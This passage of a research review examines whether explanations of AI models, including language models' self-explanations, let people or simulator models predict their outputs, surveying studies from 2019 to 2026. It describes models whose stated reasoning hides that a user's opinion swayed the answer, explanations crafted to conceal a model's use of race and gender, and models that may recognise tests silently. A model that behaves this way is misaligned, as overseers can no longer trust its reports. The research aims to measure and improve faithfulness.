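The paper's headline result, that MaNtLE is 11% more faithful than Anchors, comes from the first column, which measures fit to examples the program had already seen. On new examples, Anchors did better on average and came first in 8 of the 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. On the Adult data alone, the two scored about the same, at 56% and 57%.

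People did much better with MaNtLE than with Anchors. The human study gave LIME and Anchors their full budget of classifier runs, so this doesn't directly contradict the parser results, but the larger budget should have helped them. Readability probably explains part of the difference. A parser applies every rule automatically, whereas people found LIME's scores hard to understand and complained that the anchors applied to few cases.

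The largest gap between people and programs comes from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, whose human forecasters gained 2 points from GPT-4's explanations. On the same kind of task, but with explanations from three models, a weaker language-model simulator gained about 31 points and a stronger one about 15. Some of these gains may come from the simulators answering more often. Without explanations, the weaker simulator scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing and suggests that declining to answer counted as an error.

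Several of these studies also compare too few methods to validate a simulator's ranking. Pruthi et al. and Menon et al. each tested three kinds of explanation on people. Three methods can be ranked in six orders, so a simulator that ranked them at random would match the human order one time in six. A test of twelve methods with 150 people for each would be far more convincing, but it would need 1,800 people, and simulators are meant to avoid the expense of recruiting them.

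### Patterns that people can't use

A complete list of f's weights would be a perfect explanation for a program, because the program could use it to run a copy of f. Pruthi and colleagues rule this out by allowing only explanations that people can understand, such as highlighted words, and by including student models whose design differs from f's.

Even a readable explanation can be more useful to a program than to a person. GPT-4 forecast the invented model's outputs best when it had the exact weights. But in the apartment-price experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients of an accurate formula made larger errors than people who saw no formula. A developer who chose explanations by GPT-4's score might therefore show users more numbers than they can combine.

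Wording can matter to people without affecting the simulator. In a pilot for the MaNtLE study, people struggled with words such as "seldom", so the researchers replaced them with numerical confidence values before the main experiment. The parser had handled the original words without difficulty, so the simulated test could not have revealed the problem.

### Forecasts that ignore the explanation

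Simulators may also forecast well without using the explanation. In September 2026, Poché and colleagues found that three of their four language-model simulators agreed with each other on about 85% of forecasts. On one set of film reviews, the simulators' forecasts matched the true label almost every time, with or without explanations. The researchers suspect that simulators mostly do the classification task themselves and change only a few answers because of the explanation.

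Telling the simulators explicitly to imitate another model generally lowered their scores. Poché and colleagues recommend testing simulators on unfamiliar or difficult tasks. Step-by-step reasoning might have helped their own simulators follow the explanations more closely, but they answered without it.

A simulator that can already predict f without an explanation will underestimate how much the explanation helps people. Suppose an explanation shows how f treats self-employed applicants, who make up 20% of the test inputs. If people's accuracy on these applicants rises from 50% to 100%, their overall accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. A simulator that already got 90% of them right can gain only 2 points. The same explanation will tend to score lower as simulators improve, so a gain measured with GPT-4 in 2023 isn't comparable with one measured with GPT-5-mini in 2026.

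Rankings of explanation methods may be more stable than the size of their gains. When Poché and colleagues changed the format of their prompts, scores rose significantly for eight of ten prompt types, but the rankings under the two formats had a correlation of 0.87. That supports using simulators to narrow down a long list of methods before testing a few on people. However, this screening could discard explanations that help people but not the simulator. On the hiring questions in ALMANACS, a developer relying on GPT-4 would have discarded the stated reasons that helped the human forecasters.

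## How well do language models' own explanations predict their answers?

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) say in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that they were the first to test free-text explanations by counterfactual simulation. They proposed one measure of how often the predictions implied by an explanation are right and another of how widely the explanation applies.

### Simulation precision and generality

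Suppose a model f answers a question and explains its answer. Take a list of follow-up questions and keep only those to which the explanation implies an answer. Call this set C. For each question x in C, write h(x) for the implied answer and f(x) for the model's real answer. Then

Simulation precision = (1/|C|) Σ [h(x) = f(x)]

Simulation generality = 1 − the average of α(x, x′) over all pairs of different questions in C

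where |C| is the number of questions in C, the bracket is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, and α measures how similar two questions are. Precision is the counterpart of human precision, since it ignores questions on which the forecaster has nothing to go on. Generality is a relative of coverage, but it measures how varied the questions are instead of how many there are.

One of the paper's examples shows the procedure:

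1. GPT-4 answers "yes" to "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" It explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon.
2. Language models read the explanation and write related questions, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
3. Three crowdworkers decide whether the explanation implies "yes", "no" or neither for each question. Questions in the "neither" group drop out.
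4. GPT-4 answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the implied ones.

The explanation implies that pork belly is hard to find too, but GPT-4 answered "no". Suppose two more questions remain, "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" and "Do people in Morocco eat ham?", and GPT-4 answers both as the explanation implies. Two of the three answers then match the explanation, so precision is 67%.

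One version of α, the similarity measure used to calculate generality, divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring words such as "is" and "to". The pork belly and pepperoni questions share three of their six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. The ham question shares no words with either. The average similarity across the three pairs is 0.17, so generality is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83.

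Step 3 requires a rule about what counts as an implication. Crowdworkers could use common knowledge to fill gaps, so "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will say pigs can use them, since pigs are omnivores. A model that wrongly believes pigs are herbivores would lose a point even if it followed its explanation perfectly. "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks. Crowdworkers disagree about some cases. For example, if a model explains that monkeys don't outlive people by comparing their lifespans, it's unclear whether this implies an answer for turtles and sharks.

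### The results from 2023

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no quiz questions that require several facts. In the other task, SHP, the model picks which of two replies to an online post people preferred. The models either reasoned step by step before answering or explained their answer afterwards. People made the forecasts for StrategyQA, and GPT-4 made them for SHP. The table gives simulation precision:

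| Model and explanation | StrategyQA | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reasoning first | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5, explaining afterwards | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4, explaining afterwards | 83.9% | 91.5% |

Chen and colleagues call these explanations imprecise because guessing between two answers would score 50%. Whether the model reasoned before answering made no clear difference to precision. GPT-4's explanations were 5.5 points more precise than GPT-3.5's on the quiz questions and 6.5 points more precise on SHP.

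The SHP figures deserve less weight. GPT-4 made the forecasts there, including those about its own answers, and may find its own explanations easier to follow. People also agreed poorly about what the SHP explanations implied. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27, compared with 0.50 on the quiz questions.

To check that the measure can detect a bad explanation, the researchers made each model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Precision can fall below 50% because an argument for the wrong answer tends to imply wrong answers to related questions.

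People rated each explanation for factual correctness and coherence, and these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). Noisy ratings can't fully account for this, because different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to help them predict its answers. Generality didn't correlate with precision either, so explanations that applied to more varied questions were no more reliable.

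### Forecasting long answers

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary or a piece of medical advice. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore let the forecast h(x) be a set of possible outputs. A forecast is right if the model's output falls within the set:

Precision = P(f(x) is in h(x))

For example, an explanation might say that a summary should include the key event. For an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics, the set then contains every summary that mentions the opening ceremony.

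Listing the whole set is impossible, so the researchers approximate it. GPT-4 Turbo splits the explanation into small units, such as "the key event" and "a quotation". A new article counts as a test only if it contains a match for every unit. Precision is the share of units that appear in the new summary, so a summary that contains three of four units has a precision of 0.75. Explanations of medical advice need two lists of units, because a symptom in the question leads to a different item in the answer. The list of patient details determines whether a new question counts as a test, and the list of suggestions is used to calculate precision.

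People checked GPT-4 Turbo's explanations, using 15 explanations with three new inputs each for every combination of task and explanation type. GPT-4 Turbo then did the checking for three other models. Each cell gives generality, then precision:

| Model and explanation | News summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first (checked by people) | 0.52 / 0.81 | 0.20 / 0.51 |
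| GPT-4 Turbo, explaining afterwards (checked by people) | 0.49 / 0.89 | 0.26 / 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning first | 0.67 / 0.93 | 0.21 / 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explaining afterwards | 0.62 / 0.84 | 0.20 / 0.66 |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 0.59 / 0.84 | 0.20 / 0.46 |
| GPT-4, explaining afterwards | 0.65 / 0.78 | 0.19 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3, reasoning first | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.19 / 0.56 |
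| Llama 3.3, explaining afterwards | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.20 / 0.66 |

Explanations were more precise for news than for medical advice, though the gap disappeared for Llama when it gave its explanation after its answer. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills such as summarising better than they explain decisions that depend on knowledge. A small change to a medical question can rightly change the advice. For example, a model might tell someone who has chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if they add that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, it may tell them to stop. A prediction based on the first explanation would then be wrong even if that explanation was accurate.

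Some of the gap comes from the test itself. GPT-4 Turbo correctly split 96% of the news explanations into units, but only 57% of the medical ones. Of the new inputs, 74 of 76 articles were usable as tests, compared with 52 of 90 medical questions. In a check where the model could see its old explanation while writing its new outputs, precision rose to 1.00, so the scoring can recognise a unit when it is present. But a model that can see its old advice may repeat it even when new details call for something else.

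The generality figures also partly reflect the models' instructions, which were to avoid specifics when explaining summaries and to name the patient's details when explaining medical advice. A model's answers can more easily match an abstract explanation. For example, nearly any competent summary mentions the key event, and a reader would expect that without an explanation. Neither this study nor the 2023 one measured how well people predict the models' answers without explanations.

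### How the follow-up questions change the result

In January 2026, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* returned to StrategyQA and added the missing baseline. It also compared two ways of making follow-up questions. Language models wrote some of them freely, as in the 2023 study. The researchers produced the others with four kinds of controlled edit:

- Changing a key term, as in "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" instead of "a car".
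- Changing a quantifier, as in "Do some birds fly?" instead of "all birds".
- Adding context, as in "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?"
- Reversing an assumption. "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" becomes a question about whether a president would visit if France had one instead of a king.

The overall human gain of 2 points conceals large differences between these questions. Each row of the table covers 100 follow-ups:

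| Source of the follow-up question | People without explanations | People with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantifier | 82% | 84% |
| Added context | 76% | 82% |
| Reversed assumption | 36% | 40% |

Explanations improved people's forecasts by about 4 points on the edited questions and not at all on the questions that language models wrote. Each row has so few forecasts that none of these gains is clearly different from zero. The type of question mattered far more than the explanation. People did worse than guessing on questions with reversed assumptions, whether or not they saw an explanation.

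People's written reasons help explain the pattern. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also decided the answer to the follow-up. They added little when the follow-up was nearly a paraphrase, because people already expected the same answer. Some explanations distracted people. In one of the paper's examples, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, but the explanation, though it sounded relevant, didn't settle that.

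Explanations helped the two language-model simulators far more than they helped people, and the types of question that benefited also differed. The weaker simulator usually gained most when a term had changed. The stronger one gained most reliably when a quantifier had changed, and gained little when the edit added context, because it already predicted 62.7% of those answers correctly without them. The gains were again almost identical whether the model reasoned before answering or explained its answer afterwards.

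Without explanations, the simulators often assumed that the model would repeat its original answer, and part of their improvement came from doing this less. When GPT-4's original answer was wrong, its explanations made the simulators 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to predict that answer on the freely written questions, and at most 15 points less likely on the edited questions. This may be why simulators gained where people didn't. The simulator and the people also made the same forecast only about 60% of the time, so a simulator's gain on these questions is a poor estimate of a person's.

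### A large test on current models

Mayne and colleagues published the most favourable results in February 2026. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions about people described in six tables of data, such as whether a patient has heart disease, an employee will leave, or a bank customer will open a term deposit. A seventh dataset contained driving dilemmas. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each dataset.

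Five smaller or cheaper language models made the forecasts. For each pair, they saw the first case, the model's answer to it and the second case, then forecast the model's second answer. They did this once with the model's explanation of its first answer and once without. The researchers report the simple difference in accuracy and a version adjusted for the room left to improve:

Normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

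If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the simple gain is 10 points. The normalised gain is 10/30, or 33%, because the explanations removed a third of the errors. A normalised gain of 100% would mean perfect forecasts, and a negative one would mean the explanations made forecasts worse.

Explanations from all 18 models improved the forecasts. These six cover the range:

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
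|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

The models were right only about 58% of the time on the six tables, so a forecaster who knew the right answers would still have predicted the models' answers badly. This rules out one common way to score well without understanding the model.

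Larger models gave more predictive explanations within the Qwen family, but there was no such trend among the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The highest-scoring model has 4 billion parameters. Size matters more for another kind of explanation, in which a model names an edit to the input that would change its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026) makes the edit and checks whether the answer changes. Larger models' edits changed it more often. Prompting a model with a rationale made its edits smaller and more like a person's, but they then changed the answer less often.

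#### Would any explanation have helped?

An explanation might improve forecasts just by discussing the case sensibly, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasised her low salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed the description so that she had more education and had been at the company longer, the two models gave different answers. All five forecasters predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

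Such cases were the exception. The table shows the normalised gain for the three best models in each family (for Gemini, both models):

| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The differences are statistically clear, and Mayne and colleagues take them as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But forecasters got 88% to 95% of the gain from another model's explanation. They therefore learned mostly how a capable model would treat the case, and only a little that was specific to the model that wrote the explanation. That small part does not by itself settle whether the explanations are faithful.

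#### How robust are the gains?

The gains persisted when the prompts, the set of forecasters or the baseline changed, including when the baseline left out the model's first answer. They were smaller when the two cases in a pair were less alike, as one would expect if each explanation describes a single case.

Explanations helped better forecasters less. They raised Qwen 3 32B's forecasting accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. Gemini 3 Flash also gained less relative to its initial errors, which fell by 23%, compared with 34% for Qwen 3 32B. The average reduction of about 30% therefore depends on the choice of forecasters, none of which was among the strongest models available. The study had no human forecasters, and the results on StrategyQA suggest that people may gain less from explanations than language models do.

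The normalised gain also varied by dataset, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on the driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made forecasts worse, with a normalised gain of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers also tested two models on written questions about social stereotypes, where the gains were 9.4% and 2.9%.

In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five forecasters predicted the model's answer wrongly despite having its explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, which is a little strong because the count includes cases the forecasters would have got wrong anyway. In the income data, these failures were more common when the two people differed in education, but they didn't cluster around race, sex or age. In the cancer data, they were more common when only one of the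 two patients had received radiation therapy. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used education and radiation therapy.

Some forecasts fail because the model answers the same question differently on different runs. To estimate this effect, the researchers asked two models each question many times. A forecaster who knew the most likely answer to every question would have a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' own explanations achieved about 35%, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

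Users can partly judge which explanations to rely on by the model's stated confidence. Across all models, explanations improved forecasts by 11.9 points when the model reported high confidence, 10.2 when it reported medium and 4.5 when it reported low. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 16.8, 8.9 and 2.9. However, high confidence didn't mean that the answer was more likely to be correct.

It is still unclear which form of explanation best predicts a model's answers. In the Qwen family, the short explanations written for users helped more than the models' raw reasoning, which was about five times as long. On StrategyQA, the two forms helped about equally.

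### Training explanations and behaviour to agree

Ordinary training rewards good answers to single prompts, so nothing forces a model's description of itself to match what it does elsewhere. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, train for that match directly. In one prompt, they ask a model how it handles a class of requests. In a separate prompt, they give it a request from that class. A judge scores whether the description fits the response, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring combinations more likely. The training objective is

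loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss.

With λ = 0, only the descriptions change. With λ = 1, only the behaviour changes, and with λ = 0.5 both do.

They first tried this on a task with a known right answer. They taught a language model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. They also taught it to state that probability for half of the coins. For the other half, it could produce suitable flips but couldn't report the probability. Explanation training on 40 coins from this second half raised R² between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips from −0.23 to 0.65. On the ten coins left out of this training, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62 on the same ten.

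The second task was to describe when the model refuses requests. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B claimed that it wouldn't respond to requests involving stereotypes or discrimination, then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Pres and colleagues tested the descriptions in two ways. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash forecast whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the description. In the other, Gemini wrote new requests that the model should refuse according to its description, and the researchers counted how often it did:

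| Training | Normalised gain on 400 requests | Refused when the description implied it |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% |
| Explanations only | 0.81 | 92% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% |
| Behaviour only | −0.29 | 62% |

If Gemini got 70% of its forecasts right without descriptions, a normalised gain of 0.81 would mean it got 94% right with them, and a gain of −0.29 would mean 61%. The 400 requests are the stronger test because Gemini didn't write them to fit a particular description. In the other test, a description that mentioned only blatant cases could score well because Gemini would then write requests that any model would refuse.

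Behaviour training improved safety more. The model's failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15% to 0.5%, compared with 3.5% when the researchers trained both explanations and behaviour. But the model also refused 10% of ordinary harmless requests, up from 1%. A bank that wanted honest descriptions of an existing model would choose explanation training, since it leaves the model's decisions largely unchanged.

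A model can satisfy the judge with empty descriptions. Early versions came to claim that they would "be safe" in every situation, which fits almost any response and so doesn't help predict one. Pres and colleagues countered this by asking what the model would and wouldn't generate, and under what conditions. They also used several judges with different ethical outlooks, who would tend to disagree about a vague rule. The data still need to include both compliance and refusals. Qwen 3 8B complied with so many requests that training hardly tested its descriptions of when it would refuse. Pres and colleagues didn't test deliberately adversarial requests, and they expect the method to miss rare behaviour.

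In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* reported that training two Qwen models to explain their behaviour produced explanations that helped weak simulators but misled strong ones. The trained models' claims about what would change their behaviour were confident and specific, but often wrong. That study covered unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, whereas *Self-CTRL* asked about refusals in ten broad categories. Rules about refusing may be easier to learn and state.

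### Why the early and recent findings sound different

Chen and colleagues' 2023 study was discouraging and Mayne and colleagues' 2026 study was encouraging, but they reported similar accuracies. With explanations, people correctly forecast 77% to 84% of answers to the quiz follow-ups in the 2023 study, and forecasters in the 2026 study got 70% to 82% right. Chen and colleagues compared their result with perfect forecasts and called it low, while Mayne and colleagues compared theirs with the 64% to 75% that forecasters achieved without explanations. If people had got 70% of the quiz follow-ups right without explanations, the 2023 result would also have been a normalised gain of about a third.

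The studies also differ in which questions they count. Chen and colleagues dropped about 41% of the quiz follow-ups because the explanation implied no answer to them. If people had guessed on those with a 50% chance of being right, their accuracy at predicting GPT-4's answers would have fallen from about 82% to 69%. In the January 2026 study, people had to answer everything and got only 53% right on the freely written follow-ups, so forced guessing can't explain the whole difference. The 2023 crowdworkers had passed a qualifying test and could ask the researchers questions, which may have helped.

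Newer models may also explain themselves better, but the evidence is mixed. Limpijankit and colleagues gave GPT-4 and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same test. Claude's explanations were 6 to 9 points more precise for news and about equally precise for medical advice.

The kind of input seems to matter more. Qwen 3 8B was tested in both Mayne and colleagues' study and *Would this change your answer?*. Its explanations removed 29% of forecasting errors when the next case was a similar patient, employee or customer, but did not improve forecasts when the next case was an altered version of a prompt that had made it behave oddly. Each patient, employee or customer is described by about ten features in a table, and the model can identify in its explanation which of them counted. An open-ended prompt has no such list, and the model may never mention the detail that caused the odd behaviour.

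## Does forecasting success show that an explanation is faithful?

Mayne and colleagues describe explanations with a normalised gain of 1 as perfectly faithful. This treats a forecasting score as a measure of faithfulness. The argument behind it has three steps:

1. A faithful explanation states what drives the model's output.
2. Anyone who knows what drives the output can forecast it on new inputs.
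3. So if an explanation leads to accurate forecasts, that is evidence that it is faithful.

Leakage-adjusted simulatability relies on the same reasoning. According to *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022), it assumes that explanations are faithful if they make a model easier to simulate.

Steps 1 and 2 imply that faithful explanations lead to accurate forecasts, but unfaithful ones may too, so step 3 holds only with some probability. Suppose half of all explanations are faithful, and 90% of those pass a forecasting test. If 60% of the unfaithful ones also pass, then 60% of the explanations that pass are faithful, which is little better than the 50% before the test. If only 10% of the unfaithful ones pass, the figure is 90%.

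The argument also depends on what "faithful" means. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) finds that some researchers measure how closely an explanation's predictions match the model's outputs, while others measure how the output changes when someone alters the features the explanation names. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its steps to match the model's internal mechanism. Accurate forecasts nearly amount to behavioural faithfulness, so they establish it with little further inference. The harder question is whether they show that the model uses the features the explanation names, and uses them in the way the explanation describes.

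### A surrogate that uses the wrong feature

Suppose a bank's model approves only applicants who earn more than 30,000, and a surrogate forecasts approval only for applicants with a northern postcode. Of 1,000 applicants, 480 of the 500 in the north earn more than 30,000, as do 20 of the 500 in the south. The surrogate forecasts 960 of the 1,000 decisions correctly, and it should do about as well on held-out applicants from the same population. Then a new housing estate in the north brings in 200 more applicants, all of whom earn less than 30,000. The surrogate is wrong about all 200, and its accuracy across the 1,200 applicants falls to 80%.

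Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can match a model perfectly and still omit the features that make the model untrustworthy, if the remaining features contain enough information to reconstruct them. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then generated an explanation that left out both and mentioned prior jail time and failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation than when they saw the model itself.

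*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) measured how much fidelity explanations lose when the correlations between features change. On artificial data, explanations from MUSE, which produces sets of rules, lost the most, closely followed by those from LIME and SHAP. Explanations from ROPE, the paper's own method, lost less than 10%. The researchers trained the network on random labels, so the size of these losses may not apply to models that have learned a real pattern.

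### A table of past outputs

A table of 100,000 past applications and the model's decisions does not explain what drives those decisions, but it can still predict the model's decisions on held-out applications well. If the bank records income and debt in broad bands, 700 of 1,000 new applications might each be identical to one in the table, and the table would predict all 700 correctly. For the other 300, predicting the same decision as for the most similar past application might be right 270 times, for a total of 97%.

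The table's length is a reason to distrust its score, because a table with enough rows could fit any model. One-line rules can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of 1,000 yes-or-no outputs. If such a rule, fixed in advance, forecasts nearly all of the outputs, it almost certainly reflects a real regularity. But a short rule can still name the wrong feature, as the postcode rule does.

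### A correct account that nobody can use

A complete list of a neural network's weights correctly describes how the network computes its outputs, but only a program can use the list. A decision tree can also be too large for a person to keep in mind. One that asks ten yes-or-no questions before each decision can have 1,024 endpoints, although the ten answers behind any one decision are easy to read.

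Step 2 of the argument fails here, as it did with the eight-coefficient formula for apartment prices, because people can have a correct account and still be unable to apply it. A low score from human forecasters may therefore mean that an explanation is unfaithful or only that it is too hard to use.

### An explanation that restates the input

Suppose the explanation for a loan decision is "She earns 30,000 and owes 12,000, so her debt is 40% of her income." A forecaster who hadn't worked out that ratio may now predict the model's next decision better, because a sensible lender would take it into account. But the model might never use the ratio, in which case the explanation improved the forecast by helping the forecaster think about loans.

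This may account for much of the gain in Mayne and colleagues' study, where explanations from other models worked nearly as well as a model's own. The other models may have used the same criteria as the original model, so their explanations could have been right about it. But those models had no access to how the original model had reached its answer.

*Would this change your answer?* reports a similar result for models that forecast themselves. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. They also trained each model on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Accurate self-prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model is reporting on its own internal processes, since another model can learn to make the same predictions.

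### What varied test inputs can establish

The postcode surrogate can pass a test on ordinary inputs because few of them distinguish it from the correct explanation. Only 40 of the original 1,000 applicants do, so a random test of 50 has about a 13% chance of including none of them. A tester who suspects the surrogate can instead choose 50 applicants who are either high earners from the south or low earners from the north. An explanation based on income would predict all 50 outputs correctly, and the surrogate none. Few unfaithful explanations pass a test designed this way, so passing it is strong evidence that an explanation is faithful.

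*Would this change your answer?* gives a real example, in which Google's language model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. The arithmetic may have been too hard, or the names "max" and "min" may have misled the model. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which left the arithmetic unchanged, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. These results rule out difficult arithmetic as the main cause and suggest that any names implying a range would mislead the model.

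Reliable forecasts may also be all that a user needs. Pres and colleagues take this view, arguing that it would help to know that a model refuses every request containing the word "bomb", even though this is a poor policy, because people could then predict when it would refuse too much or too little. Similarly, a bank manager could use the postcode surrogate to estimate next month's approvals, as long as the applicants stay similar. But a rejected applicant needs an explanation that forecasts what happens when she changes something, and the surrogate doesn't do this, because moving north wouldn't get her a loan.

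### What agreement in outputs leaves open

Suppose the bank's model also approves any application that contains a certain phrase, and the phrase occurs in one application in 100,000. An explanation that mentions only income has a 99% chance of getting a perfect score on 1,000 random applications, yet anyone who knew the phrase could use it to get a loan. A perfect score on 1,000 random inputs shows, with 95% confidence, that the explanation fails on at most about 0.3% of inputs drawn from the same distribution, but it doesn't limit how often the explanation fails on inputs chosen by an adversary.

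Mayne and colleagues accept that their score describes average behaviour and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. The models they tested had no clear reason to misreport their reasoning, and it is unclear whether the results would hold for a model that was trying to hide its reasoning.

An explanation could forecast a model's output perfectly on every possible input and still describe the wrong mechanism. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another computes n(n + 1)/2. The two programs always give the same result, so an explanation of one forecasts the other's output equally well.

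Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, apply this objection to language models. They argue that existing faithfulness tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. They consider this consistency necessary for faithfulness but not proof of it, because the computation that writes the explanation may differ from the one that chose the answer. When they ran several published tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed between tests, so passing one is weak evidence of passing another.

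How much the mechanism matters depends on the question. A loan applicant needs to know whether income decides the outcome, and changing the income can show that. A developer may want to know whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised a test. There may be no change to the prompt that isolates this factor, so the developer needs to know about the mechanism itself.

### Training a model on the score

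Developers can also reward a model for explanations that lead to accurate forecasts. The score may then rise because the explanations have improved or because the model has become easier to forecast. Suppose accuracy with explanations rises from 75% to 85%:

| | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| After training, if the explanations improve | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
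| After training, if the answers become easier to forecast | 80% | 85% | 5 points |

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, measured forecasting accuracy with and without a model's reasoning. They trained models to write step-by-step reasoning from which a simulator could forecast the model's answer to a changed question. A second simulator made the same forecasts from the original answer without the reasoning. In one set of experiments, the original question contained a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the changed question left it out. In another, the changed questions were related ones that a language model wrote.

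For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the improvement came from better reasoning in six of eight comparisons. In the other two, both with related questions, the simulator that didn't see the reasoning also improved, so the model's answers had become easier to forecast. The largest gains were in the comparisons that used cues. On one dataset, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

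In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut, and a cue adds that the user thinks the answer is no. The model answers "no" with the cue and "yes" without it. Before training, its reasoning didn't give the user's opinion as a reason for its answer. After training, it first argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view. The training rewards models for admitting such influence, but they may remain just as easily influenced.

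The improvement was much smaller for cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts scored the simulator by the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers and the share of uninfluenced answers it identified correctly. For Qwen3-235B, this score rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favour an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues that oppose one.

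Even a larger gain doesn't prove that the explanations have improved, because training can instead change the model's behaviour to fit its existing explanations. Self-CTRL can train either the explanations or the behaviour. To tell which changed, a tester can save the outputs and explanations from before training. If the new explanations forecast the old outputs better than the old explanations did, the explanations have improved as descriptions of the original model. If the old explanations forecast the new outputs better than they forecast the old ones, the behaviour has changed.

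Changing a model's behaviour to match its explanation can make the explanation true, but it may also make the model worse at its task. If a model refuses every loan and the explanation is that it does so, the explanation is perfectly faithful and the decisions are easy to forecast, but the model can't pick out good borrowers. Pres and colleagues warn that training for consistency may discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words. In Hase and Potts's experiments, though, the models' accuracy on their tasks typically changed by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

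### Tests that tell the cases apart

A different test exposes each of the four cases:

| Explanation | Forecasts on ordinary new inputs | Additional test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
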